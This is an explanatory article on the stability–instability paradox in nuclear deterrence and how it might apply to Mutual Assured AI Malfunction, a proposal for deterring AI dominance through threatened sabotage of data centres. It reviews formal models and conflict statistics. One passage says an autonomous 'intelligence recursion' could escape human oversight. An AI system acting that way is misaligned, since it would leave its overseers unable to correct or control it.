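# The stability–instability paradox in mutual deterrence of AI development

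## What are the stability–instability paradox and mutual deterrence of AI projects?

The stability–instability paradox is a claim from nuclear strategy that when two rivals can destroy each other, and so avoid all-out war, they become more likely to fight in smaller ways, such as border clashes, proxy wars or limited conventional attacks. Western strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s with the Soviet Union in mind. Scholars have since applied it to India and Pakistan, Russia and NATO, and the United States and China.

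In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed that something similar to nuclear deterrence could restrain states from racing towards overwhelmingly powerful AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as they named it, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them. If the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds, the stability–instability paradox may apply to MAIM too.

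### Deterrence and mutual vulnerability

Deterring a rival means using a threat to persuade it that an action would do it more harm than good. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe deterrence more broadly as "shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior", which includes vague threats as well as exact ones. Under either definition, the rival has to believe the threat. A state that threatens a response it would never carry out deters nobody for long, and much of nuclear strategy has involved working out which threats a sane government would carry out.

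Strategists rank hostile actions by severity on an escalation ladder. In a nuclear rivalry, the top rung is all-out nuclear war, followed by limited nuclear use and then conventional war between regular armies. At the bottom are proxy wars, the use of paramilitary forces, and probing along disputed frontiers, all of which Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, groups as sub-conventional. Probing is limited hostile action meant to gain something while staying below a rival's threshold for a serious response.

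A state can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive the other side's first strike. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, called this the ability to "strike second", and strategists now call it a second-strike capability. Many people at the time assumed that a stalemate already existed and would largely maintain itself. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, for example, had reasoned that if air power had abolished global war, the West should ask how little effort would keep it abolished.

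Wohlstetter was worried about a practical danger. In the 1950s, Kurita recounts, the United States feared that a surprise Soviet attack would cripple its bomber force. Building forces that could survive such an attack would take years and a great deal of money, so in the meantime the United States planned to attack at the first sign that the Soviet Union was about to. The Soviet Union had the same fear about its own forces and adopted a similar doctrine in the 1960s. Each side now had a reason to attack early because the other did. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to develop the theory of nuclear stability, thought that perhaps the main incentive to start a total war was the fear of being "a poor second for not going first".

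Secure second strikes on both sides remove that fear. If neither side can destroy enough of the other's arsenal to escape retaliation, neither gains by rushing to strike first. Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each side can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is nuclear deterrence that rests on both sides having a secure second strike. It requires societies to be vulnerable and retaliatory forces to be safe. Arms controllers therefore came to regard inaccurate missiles, which are useful only against cities, as helpful to stability, and missile defences as a threat to it.

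The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that no country would be better off fighting an all-out nuclear war than making the concessions needed to avoid it. This is a stronger claim than saying that every country would end the war worse off than it began. Britain and France ended the Second World War worse off, but it still made sense for them to fight because a Nazi victory would have been worse. The destruction in a nuclear war could also come within days or hours, so neither side could count on having long to negotiate an end to it.

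Cold War arms controllers mostly used "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side had an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis or to build up its nuclear forces. In arguments about the paradox, the term has a narrower meaning, which is a low likelihood that conventional war will escalate to the nuclear level. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) defends this as the term's original meaning in those arguments. The same definition can be applied to any escalation ladder, so that strategic stability is a low chance that a lower-level conflict will escalate to the highest level. Kapur adds that this chance depends on decision-makers' perceptions, which may change, and is not an objective fact.

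### The paradox as Snyder and Jervis stated it

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, gave the argument its most widely cited form in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". The balance of terror was the nuclear one, and the balance of power was the conventional one. In the passage that Kurita quotes, Snyder wrote that "the greater the stability" of the nuclear balance, "the lower the stability of the overall balance" where less violent conflict is concerned. If neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and both know it, Snyder expected that "they will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war" than if the nuclear balance were unstable. Snyder thought rivals would also feel freer to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, so the "lower levels" of conflict in the original argument were not necessarily very low.

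Jervis later summarized this in a 1984 book, writing that the more stable the military balance is against all-out nuclear war, the "less stable at lower levels of violence" it becomes. Krepon quotes the sentence in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*. In 1988, Jervis put it more cautiously when he described the reasoning of people who doubted how much nuclear weapons could deter. In their view, the weapons would at best keep the nuclear peace, and they "may even facilitate" violence at lower levels.

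Snyder was not the first to have this idea, and he apparently did not call it the stability–instability paradox. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, trace a clear statement of it to the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart in 1956. According to Krepon, Liddell Hart had already written in 1954 that, to the extent that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it increased the possibility of limited war through "widespread local aggression".

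Some writers also use "stability–instability paradox" for the claim that states fight more after they first acquire nuclear weapons, or after they enlarge their arsenals. The standard version, as Kroenig and Trager describe it, compares more stable with less stable nuclear balances between states that already have the weapons. In this version, a stable balance can raise the chance of smaller conflicts without making any particular one happen. Theorists disagree about how the effect comes about.

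### The fear for Western Europe

Snyder's generation was thinking of Europe. According to figures that Kapur cites, NATO had fewer than twenty-five effective fighting divisions in 1955, while the Soviets had twenty-eight to thirty divisions in Eastern Europe and another sixty to seventy in the western Soviet Union. The United States tried to make up the difference with the doctrine of massive retaliation, which the Eisenhower administration announced in 1954. Under this doctrine, even a conventional invasion of Western Europe could bring American nuclear strikes on the Soviet homeland.

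This threat was believable while the Soviet Union could do little in return. As the Soviet arsenal grew, carrying out the threat to protect France or Germany would have invited the destruction of the United States, and both governments could see this. The stronger Soviet army might then seize territory in the West, confident that no American president would order a suicidal response. Krepon describes massive retaliation as a bluff that the Soviets could call, and quotes Snyder's view in 1961 that they still had "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity". According to Kapur, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev explicitly used this argument when threatening action against Berlin between 1958 and 1962.

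Washington responded by raising the chance that an invasion would turn nuclear. It stationed troops in Europe partly as a trip wire, and it deployed tactical nuclear weapons there that, in a war, would either come under attack from the invaders or be fired. It also drew up options for limited nuclear strikes, on the theory that a president might actually order one. These measures amounted to deliberately making the nuclear balance less stable, though Kroenig and Trager note that American strategists avoided saying so and talked of "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one.

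The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, which makes the case hard to interpret. Kapur takes the absence of an invasion as a sign that the American measures worked, which would mean that the danger was real and that NATO averted it. But Kurita points out that it is debatable whether the Soviet Union wanted to invade at all, and later analysts seriously questioned whether its conventional advantage was as large as NATO had believed. The superpowers did compete through proxy wars and repeated crises, and for Krepon the term "stability–instability paradox" describes this pattern of much bloodshed but no direct war. Europe illustrates the paradox's logic well, but the absence of a war there is only weak evidence for it.

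Strategists still apply the idea, including to the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, find that a limited conventional war is more likely in maritime East Asia today than a land war was in Cold War Europe, and that such a war could escalate to a limited nuclear war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

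Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja restated the case in reply to critics. The threats are meant to prevent any one state from seeking sole possession of superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them. Some of these weapons, such as an effective missile defence, might undermine nuclear deterrence. The argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon, because the decisive advantage would be the pace of invention. Rivals can bear the harm from most military advantages, but Hendrycks and Khoja think this one would probably let its owner dominate everyone else completely. In their view, no promise of good behaviour would help. Russia, for example, would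 hardly be reassured if the United States promised to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

They also expect that the lead could open up quickly, most likely through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development fully autonomously and each generation builds the next. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but a state that started a recursion might pull far ahead before the other caught up. It might also lose control of the AI, because humans would have little oversight while the systems designed their successors. The risk of losing control gives even the state's allies a reason to want the project stopped.

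Hendrycks and Khoja think that capable states could stop a frontier AI project because such projects are currently easy to damage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it would rather use to stay ahead.

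A state would therefore have both a strong motive and the means to disable a rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence. A government that foresees this has less reason to make the bid, so the threat acts as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the threat as self-defence, and say that others could consider such a bid an act of war.

MAIM's authors describe the possible responses as a ladder of their own:

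1. Espionage, to find out what a rival is building and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage, meaning hidden interference that slows or degrades the project and that the state behind it can deny.
3. Overt cyberattack, where the attacker no longer tries to hide that it is disrupting the project or the infrastructure it depends on.
4. Kinetic attack, which is physical force, such as a missile strike on a data centre.
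5. Broader hostilities, in which states threaten or attack things that have nothing to do with AI. Here the AI ladder runs into the ordinary military one, with nuclear war at its top.

States need not escalate in strict order, but Hendrycks and Khoja picture rivals applying "escalating interventions" to a state that presses on, partly to slow it down and partly to show how far they are willing to go. A state can use an early, mild attack to show a rival government that it has crossed a red line, a threshold that triggers a response, even if nobody had clearly drawn the line.

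Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM both as a plan for governments and as a description of the situation that already exists between the leading AI powers, since each has ways to disrupt the others' projects and would have reason to use them against a bid for dominance. On this view, governments can either leave the situation as it is or make it safer through measures such as agreed escalation ladders and more openness about data centres. The claim is stronger about states' ability to disrupt rival projects than about their willingness to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja grant that governments do not yet widely see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they rely on norms shifting as national security officials come to understand the stakes.

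MAIM's name deliberately echoes MAD, but MAD deters by the prospect of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM deters by the prospect of preemption, in which a rival disables the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Critics have focused on the difference, among them Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. MAIM's defenders also ask less of it than the world has asked of MAD, since it would have to hold only for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that they can verify.

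If deterrence does hold, fear of strikes on data centres, and of the war that could follow, keeps governments off the upper rungs. But if Snyder and Jervis were right about nuclear rivals, that safety could make spying and low-level sabotage more tempting. These are the lower rungs, where interference is covert or limited and stops short of open force. In the nuclear case, smaller conflicts were an unintended side effect, whereas under MAIM, states are expected to use the lower rungs as warnings.

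## Why would safety at the top of the ladder encourage conflict lower down?

The stability–instability paradox has two different explanations, and they disagree about how dangerous a small conflict between nuclear powers is.

In Snyder's version, small conflicts are fairly safe because neither side expects the other to start an all-out war over a border post. The side with stronger conventional forces can therefore use them much as it would have before 1945. NATO feared that the Soviet Union might do this.

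In the other version, small conflicts are tempting because they are dangerous. A state makes a limited attack, and its victim accepts the loss, even though it could win the fight, because fighting back might lead to nuclear war. Nuclear weapons therefore protect the attacker, which may well be the weaker side. Kapur explains Pakistan's behaviour towards India in roughly this way.

The two versions imply opposite policies. If attackers are bold because escalation is too unlikely, raising the chance of escalation should restrain them, as NATO hoped it would in Europe. But if victims are timid because escalation is too likely, raising that chance further would make them more timid.

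### How a small fight can threaten a large war

Both explanations depend on a connection between the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and the top one. The obvious connection would be a threat to answer a small attack with a nuclear strike, but, as with massive retaliation, a rival with a secure second strike would not believe the threat.

Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can threaten to take a step short of starting a nuclear war, such as sending troops into a disputed city, that might lead to a nuclear war neither side had chosen. Schelling wrote in 1966 that a main consequence of limited war, and possibly a main purpose of fighting one, "is to raise the risk of larger war".

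*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) lists some of the ways a limited conflict could escalate. Warning systems sometimes fail, and a false alarm is more convincing during a war than in peacetime. A unit with a misread map or a faulty GPS receiver may end up somewhere that makes a minor dispute look like a threat to the other state's existence. In a long war, each side also has reason to attack the other's communications, which could leave a government doubting whether it can still retaliate. All of these become more likely the longer the fighting lasts.

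Even a small chance of an enormous loss matters. If a state would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values in a nuclear war, then joining a fight with a one-in-200 chance of causing that war carries an average loss of 5 units from that risk. The danger of nuclear war therefore also affects decisions lower on the ladder. Schelling's threat makes attacking riskier, but it also makes resisting an attack riskier, and which effect matters more depends on the situation.

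### A numerical example

Suppose a nuclear catastrophe would do each side 1,000 units of harm, and the attacker values the prize, perhaps a strip of territory, at 10 units. Let *r* be the probability that a fight over the prize becomes a nuclear catastrophe.

In Case A, the attacker is stronger. The defender's troops will resist automatically, whatever their government would prefer, and they will lose. The attacker therefore expects to gain 10 and to pay 1,000 × *r* in risk. It attacks if 1,000 × *r* is less than 10, which means if *r* is below 1%. (Strictly, the attacker would lose the prize as well in a catastrophe, which lowers the threshold to 0.99%.)

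In Case B, the attacker is weaker, and the defender can choose whether to respond. Leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, if the defender fights, the attacker loses 5 and the defender ends up 4 better off than if it had not responded. The defender will therefore fight only if 1,000 × *r* is less than 4, which means *r* must be below 0.4%. Below that figure, the attacker expects resistance and does not probe. Above it, the attacker can probe and keep what it takes, as long as an unanswered probe has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

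| Chance that a fight becomes a catastrophe | Case A: stronger attacker | Case B: weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Attacks, because the prize is worth 10 and the risk costs 2 | Stays at home, because the defender would gain 4 by fighting at a risk costing 2 |
| 0.7% | Attacks, because the risk costs 7 | Probes, because the risk of fighting would cost the defender 7 |
| 2% | Stays at home, because the risk costs 20 | Probes, because the risk of fighting would cost the defender 20 |

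So reducing the risk of escalation from 2% to 0.7% leads to an attack in Case A, while raising it from 0.2% to 0.7% leads to a probe in Case B. Those who attribute small conflicts to nuclear stability and those who attribute them to nuclear danger may each be right about different pairs of states.

With these numbers, no level of risk would stop both attackers. But if the defender gained 12 rather than 4 by fighting, it would resist at any risk below 1.2%, and a risk between 1% and 1.2% would deter both attackers. If catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, such a range exists only when the defender gains more from resisting than the attacker would gain from winning.

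Some proposals aim to deter small attacks by keeping some danger in the relationship. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, describes a policy of "optimum instability", which seeks enough instability to discourage conventional aggression but not so much that it invites disaster. The policy makes sense in Case A. In Case B, there may be no optimum, because instability can paralyse the defender before it worries the attacker.

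### Why the attack can be safer than the reply

The condition about the unanswered probe shows that a single figure for "the risk of escalation" can mislead. The attacker considers the risk of escalation from its own action, while the defender considers the risk from responding. The attacker wants the first risk to be low and the second to be high.

*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional coercion in nuclear crises, describes how a state might make a limited gain that its opponent is reluctant to reverse, for example by seizing a small area. To reverse the loss, the opponent would have to send in more forces or open a second front. Either step could lead towards nuclear war, so it may prefer to accept the loss. The attacker can then repeat this, which strategists call "salami-slicing".

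The argument combines the two explanations of the paradox. The attacker counts on stability to keep its limited operation limited, and on danger to make the victim afraid of going further.

According to *Threading the Needle*, safety at the top of the ladder makes successful coercion possible lower down only under two conditions. The attacker needs a second-strike capability strong enough that its victim cannot sensibly threaten even limited nuclear use in reply. It also needs a military option that can succeed within limits on location, targets, force and duration. An operation small enough to be safe is often too small to succeed, so *Threading the Needle* predicts that opportunities for successful coercion will be rare.

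Other scholars doubt that even a careful attacker can count on a war staying limited. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, thought that once fighting had gone far enough to set off a trip wire, more of it "serves no useful purpose". An attacker can win a conventional battle and still fail to keep the loser from escalating. If Waltz was right, governments that understand the danger should mostly avoid fighting. But this objection is weakest for very small actions, which stay well short of any trip wire.

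### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

Governments can also choose how much force to use, which the example above left out. In traditional theories of nuclear brinkmanship, rivals take turns raising the risk of disaster until one gives way, and the size of their armies hardly matters. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, instead built a model in which using more force improves a state's chance of winning if events stay under control, but also makes them more likely to get out of control.

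In Powell's model, the challenger moves first by deciding how much force to bring. That choice determines its chance of winning a conventional fight and sets the minimum and maximum risk of nuclear escalation. The defender then chooses a level of risk within that range. The challenger can either quit or stand firm, and if it stands firm, the defender has the same choice. The challenger doesn't know for certain how determined the defender is.

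The proofs in the online appendix to *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* show that if the challenger brings only a little force, neither side backs down and they have a limited fight. Even the highest risk that the defender can create is less than the challenger will tolerate, so the defender gains nothing by raising the risk and chooses the minimum. If the challenger brings more force than a certain threshold, a determined defender can raise the risk to the most that the challenger will tolerate, and the challenger may then quit.

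The challenger therefore has a reason to hold back some of its strength. In Powell's summary of an earlier version, for the Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), a challenger facing a more determined defender limits its force so that it cannot be "outbid in a contest of resolve". In the 2015 paper, the challenger brings less force the more likely the defender is to be the more determined side.

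Powell then considers a sharper trade-off, in which each addition of force brings more nuclear risk than before. He treats this as a less stable strategic balance. It makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low levels.

A simplified version with the earlier numbers shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the challenger's chance of winning, which rises with the force it uses, and suppose the risk of catastrophe is *k* × *p*². A larger *k* means a sharper trade-off. With a prize worth 10 and a catastrophe worth −1,000, the challenger expects to gain about 10*p* − 1,000*kp*² and does best by choosing *p* = 0.005/*k*, or *p* = 1 if 0.005/*k* is more than 1.

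- If *k* is 0.5%, the challenger uses all the force it has and is sure to win, at a 0.5% risk of catastrophe.
- If *k* is 1%, it uses only enough force for a 50% chance of winning, at a 0.25% risk.
- If *k* is 2%, it settles for a 25% chance of winning, at a risk of about 0.13%.

Under the sharper trade-off, the challenger still attacks but uses less force. This simplified version leaves out the defender's bidding, which has the same effect in Powell's model. When force brings more risk, the challenger has to use less of it to avoid being outbid. Neither side backs down at that lower level, so a small fight takes place.

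Powell presents this as a formal version of the stability–instability paradox. It matches Snyder's account of large conventional wars, which become more likely when the nuclear balance is more stable. For the least violent conflicts, however, it reverses Jervis's summary that stability at the top makes the lower levels less stable. In Powell's model, instability at the top produces more of these conflicts, because challengers scale down what would otherwise have been larger ones.

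The paradox's predictions therefore depend heavily on what counts as a low level of conflict. Critics writing for the online publication E-International Relations point out that neither Snyder nor Powell says where low, medium and high levels begin. They were responding to a claim that the paradox leaves Western countries free to arm Ukraine as long as they do not fight Russia directly, and they argue that the theory is too vague to support such a precise line. Their objection is fair, and it applies equally to using the theory to predict how much sabotage there will be.

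### Schram's model and the defender's nerve

Powell assumes that the defender can raise the nuclear risk in a way that the challenger sees and believes. In the appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), Schram questions this, since a defender could easily lie about having put its forces on a hair trigger. Moving troops is harder to fake, but it also changes who would win the fight, whereas Powell assumes that the defender can change the risk without affecting who would win.

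In Schram's own model, the defender first chooses how strong its conventional forces will be. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender decides whether to give in or fight. Neither side values the prize enough to start a nuclear war deliberately, but a conventional war between them could become nuclear by accident. The war ends in either a conventional victory or a nuclear exchange, whichever comes first. Conventional victory comes quickly when one side is much stronger and slowly when the two are evenly matched, and the danger of a nuclear exchange continues for as long as they fight.

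If the defender's chance of winning is *p*, the probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

*np*(1 − *p*) / (*α* + *np*(1 − *p*)),

where *n* measures how readily war turns nuclear and *α* how quickly it tends to end by conventional means. With the values that Schram uses to draw one of the graphs (*n* = 0.04 and *α* = 0.1), an even contest has about a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, this falls to about 3.5%.

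To deter a challenge, the defender's forces have to pass two tests:

- The defender must be willing to fight, which requires *p* to be at least 1 − *αv*<sub>D</sub>/(*c*<sub>D</sub> + *nN*<sub>D</sub>).
- The challenger must expect to do badly out of a fight, which requires *p* to be at least *αv*<sub>C</sub>/(*c*<sub>C</sub> + *nN*<sub>C</sub>).

Here *v* is the value of the prize, *c* is the running cost of the war and *N* is the loss in a nuclear exchange, for the defender (D) or the challenger (C). As *n* rises, the first requirement becomes harder to meet and the second becomes easier. Only the harder one matters, because forces that meet it also meet the other.

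Schram finds that when both sides value the prize highly, the obstacle is usually the challenger's expected costs. This is close to Case A, and more nuclear risk helps the defender. When neither side cares much about the prize, the obstacle is usually the defender's willingness to fight. This is close to Case B, and more nuclear risk hurts the defender.

We can see the size of these effects by using the parameter values behind another of Schram's graphs. Suppose the prize is worth 20 to the defender and 9 to the challenger. If *n* doubles from 0.03 to 0.06, the defender needs a 55% chance of winning to deter a challenge, down from 75%. If the prize is worth only 10 to the defender and 3 to the challenger, the same doubling raises the required chance from 72% to 76%.

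A challenger will run nuclear risks for something it hardly wants because it expects the defender to decide that the thing isn't worth fighting over. Schram suggests that nuclear risk helped to protect places like West Germany, which mattered a great deal to both superpowers, but could weaken deterrence in disputes like many of those in Latin America, Africa and Asia during the Cold War.

Schram's model also separates the number of challenges from the number of wars. In the model, more nuclear risk always means fewer wars, sometimes because it deters the challenger and sometimes because the defender gives in. A region could therefore have less fighting while one state takes more and more from another, which makes it hard to test the paradox by counting armed clashes. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* also uses a simple formal model to predict when the paradox will hold.

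Schram disagrees with Powell about what happens once fighting is likely. In Powell's model, more force always brings more risk, so nuclear danger leads to restraint. In Schram's, overwhelming force can reduce the risk by ending the war sooner. A defender that would have had the advantage anyway may respond to nuclear danger by sending more troops, while one that would have been badly outmatched may send fewer.

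Schram's main example is Hungary in 1956, where 30,000 Soviet troops invaded and crushed the revolution in about a week. When Khrushchev's son later asked him why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that perhaps they hadn't had time. The story fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Governments have many reasons to end a revolution quickly, as Schram acknowledges, and the Soviet Union might have sent just as many troops if nuclear weapons had never existed.

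Another limit of the model is that only the defender can build up its forces, and Schram notes that some of the results may fail if the challenger can do so too. The defender also has no option between giving in and going to war, such as a small reprisal. Schram singles out "gray-zone conflict", in which states use limited means against targets of low value, as a subject that still needs work. Covert sabotage belongs in this category, so neither Powell's model nor Schram's applies to it without some adjustment.

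### When the paradox applies

Two features of a crisis help show which explanation is likely to fit: whether either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first, and whether leaders can control how far the fighting goes. Political scientists have combined these features to sort nuclear crises into four types.

In a **stability–instability crisis**, nobody has much reason to use nuclear weapons first, and leaders have firm control over events. These are the conditions for Snyder's version of the paradox. Who wins should depend largely on the conventional balance and very little on the nuclear one. Governments should also be willing to enter such crises over fairly minor matters, because they don't expect to lose control of them. The 2017 standoff between Indian and Chinese troops at Doklam, in the Himalayas, is an example.

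In a **brinkmanship crisis**, there is still no advantage in using nuclear weapons first, but leaders have less control. The danger comes from events that nobody has chosen, as in Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and the more determined side tends to win. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the usual example.

A **staircase crisis** is one that leaders can control but in which at least one side might benefit from using nuclear weapons first. For instance, a state with a weak army might plan to use a few nuclear weapons against an invasion. The danger is that one side will deliberately escalate.

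In a **firestorm crisis**, leaders have reasons to strike first and little control over events. A future crisis between the United States and North Korea might be one. Governments should enter such a crisis only when their most vital interests are at stake.

Leaders have more control over a conflict when they alone can order nuclear use, each side knows the other's red lines, the fighting is far from nuclear forces, and the two governments can talk to each other. States have the least reason to use nuclear weapons first when both sides have a secure second strike and neither plans to rely on early nuclear use. Discussions of the paradox usually start from a secure second strike, but that meets only part of one condition, so two states could both be certain they could retaliate and still be unable to keep a border war under control.

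In Case B, the victim might hold back against a weaker attacker because it expects the attacker to use nuclear weapons deliberately, or because it thinks neither government could control what followed. Better communication and command would do more to reduce the second fear than the first.

Leaders can also be wrong about what kind of crisis they are in. The 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan is one of the most frequently discussed examples of the paradox, but the typology classes it as a staircase crisis because Pakistan had reasons to threaten first use. Even so, conventional strength seems to have decided the outcome, and Pakistan might have been less willing to start the war if it had foreseen this. An attacker can believe that nuclear weapons will shield it and learn only after attacking that its victim is prepared to fight.

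## Do nuclear-armed rivals fight more small conflicts?

The theory allows either answer, so political scientists have turned to the historical record. Most use the Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset, a list of occasions when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The most severe disputes on the list are wars, usually defined as those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Researchers divide the record into pair-years, such as the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962. They check whether disputes are more common, and wars rarer, when both states have nuclear weapons.

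Their results conflict, largely because they compare nuclear-armed pairs with different things.

### Rauchhaus's finding and the challenges to it

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) covers every pair of states in the world and measures limited uses of force separately from war. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the states took more risks in lower-level disputes. Rauchhaus saw this pattern as support for the stability–instability paradox. When only one state had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were both more likely.

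Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the evidence in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). Among other changes, they controlled for whether a pair had fought before. Rivals often acquire nuclear weapons because they are already in conflict, so a study that ignores this history will wrongly attribute the conflict to the weapons. Both of Rauchhaus's findings about nuclear-armed pairs disappeared in their reanalysis. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Sanaei, 2021) summarizes it as finding little evidence that these pairs had either a lower risk of war or a higher risk of smaller disputes. Bell and Miller did find that nuclear-armed states were more likely to target weaker opponents that had no nuclear weapons.

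Even that result may not hold. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) found that the result depended heavily on pooling all pairs of states as if they were alike. With methods that allow for differences between pairs, the emboldening effect was much less robust, while other states were clearly less likely to target a nuclear-armed one. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, also by Suh, adds that nuclear-armed states get into fewer disputes whether or not the opponent also has nuclear weapons.

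Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, also object to pooling all pairs of states. Most pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no nuclear weapons and nothing to fight about, so almost any two great powers look prone to conflict by comparison. In their own data, which run from 1954 to 2010, Bailo and Goldsmith give each pair of states a score for each year. The score is 0 if there was no dispute and rises with hostility and battle deaths.

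| Who has nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan alone (both) | 1 | 21 | 3.54 |

Twenty-five of the 44 nuclear-armed pairs had no recorded conflict, and some of them, such as Britain and France, are allies. India and Pakistan make up only 2% of the nuclear-armed pair-years, but by these averages they account for about 27% of the total conflict score. Five pairs account for roughly 85% of it: India and Pakistan, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China, and the United States paired with each of China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. The answer therefore depends on a handful of relationships, even with a sample of 1,115 pair-years, so Bell and Miller's failure to find an effect is only weak evidence that there is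 none.

### Measuring stability itself

These studies mostly cover what happens when states have nuclear weapons. Snyder's argument was about how stable the balance is between states that already have them, and Kroenig and Trager set out to test that argument.

In their model, either of two states can start a conventional war. If one does, both decide simultaneously whether to launch a nuclear attack. Let *b* be a state's chance of winning a nuclear war by striking first, which is high when the other side's arsenal is vulnerable. A state with a high enough *b* would want to strike as soon as a conventional war began. Its rival would expect this and would rather launch its weapons than lose them. Both governments can foresee this, so neither starts the conventional war.

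Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 and a dissatisfied state holds 0.4 of it. A conventional war would bring it 0.5 on average, after costs. Striking first with nuclear weapons is worth

*b* − *N*(1 − *b*),

where *N* measures the cost of nuclear war. If *N* is 10 and *b* is 0.97, a first strike is worth 0.67. This is more than 0.5, so a conventional war would turn nuclear, and the state leaves things as they are. If the rival protects its arsenal better and *b* falls to 0.90, a first strike is worth −0.1. As long as the rival has no reason to strike first either, a conventional war will now stay conventional, and the dissatisfied state starts one.

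In this example, the switch comes when *b* is about 0.95, and if *N* is 100, it comes at 0.995. Once the first strike is unattractive, making the rival's arsenal even safer changes nothing. The model therefore fits rivals that are moving away from a disarming first strike better than rivals that have both had secure arsenals for decades.

Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that other assumptions can reverse the result. For example, if nuclear war comes about by chance and heavier fighting makes it more likely, instability can lead to more conflict, as in Case B above. They expect this to be the exception.

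For the statistical test, they gathered data on the arsenals and delivery systems of all nuclear-armed states, covering 624 pair-years and 46 disputes between 1950 and 1992. Their simplest measure counts a pair as stable if each state can reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had disputes in 32 of 306 pair-years (10%), compared with 14 of 318 (4%) for unstable pairs.

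The gap is larger with controls for distance, relative capabilities, democracy and trade. Moving from an unstable to a stable balance then raises the estimated chance of a dispute by 952%, from about 0.05% a year to about 0.5% for a pair with average characteristics. The estimates are very imprecise, and the 95% range for a stable pair runs from almost zero to 3.4%. Two stricter measures that account for arsenal size gave results in the same direction.

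The disputes in this test include threats and shows of force, so it provides much more evidence about confrontations than about the conventional wars in the model. The simplest measure of stability is also easy to meet. According to Kroenig and Trager's appendix, the United States and the Soviet Union could each reach the other with nuclear weapons from 1956, two years before Wohlstetter warned that the balance of terror was delicate.

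Unstable pairs may also be peaceful for reasons unrelated to instability. The appendix lists no reliable means for Israel or South Africa to reach any other nuclear-armed state, so every pair that includes one of them should count as unstable. Bailo and Goldsmith's data show no conflict between Israel and Britain over 44 years, and Israel's weak nuclear reach is unlikely to be the reason. States with long-range missiles and bombers tend to be great powers, which have more to quarrel about.

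Kroenig and Trager checked whether states that expect to quarrel build more secure arsenals, which would produce the same pattern. The result held when they excluded the US-Soviet and India-Pakistan pairs. They also controlled for how likely each pair was to become stable, which reduced the effect to an increase of roughly 400%. But they based their estimate of that likelihood only on the two states' national capabilities, which are a poor guide to how much two governments expect to fight.

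*Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox* also tests only nuclear-armed pairs, from 1950 to 2001, using an index of how far each state could threaten the other's existence. The ability to pose such a threat emboldened potential attackers, especially under the conditions that the paradox describes, but did not deter attacks. This supports the paradox, although the evidence comes from many of the same pairs and years that Kroenig and Trager used.

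### Three rivalries and their synthetic twins

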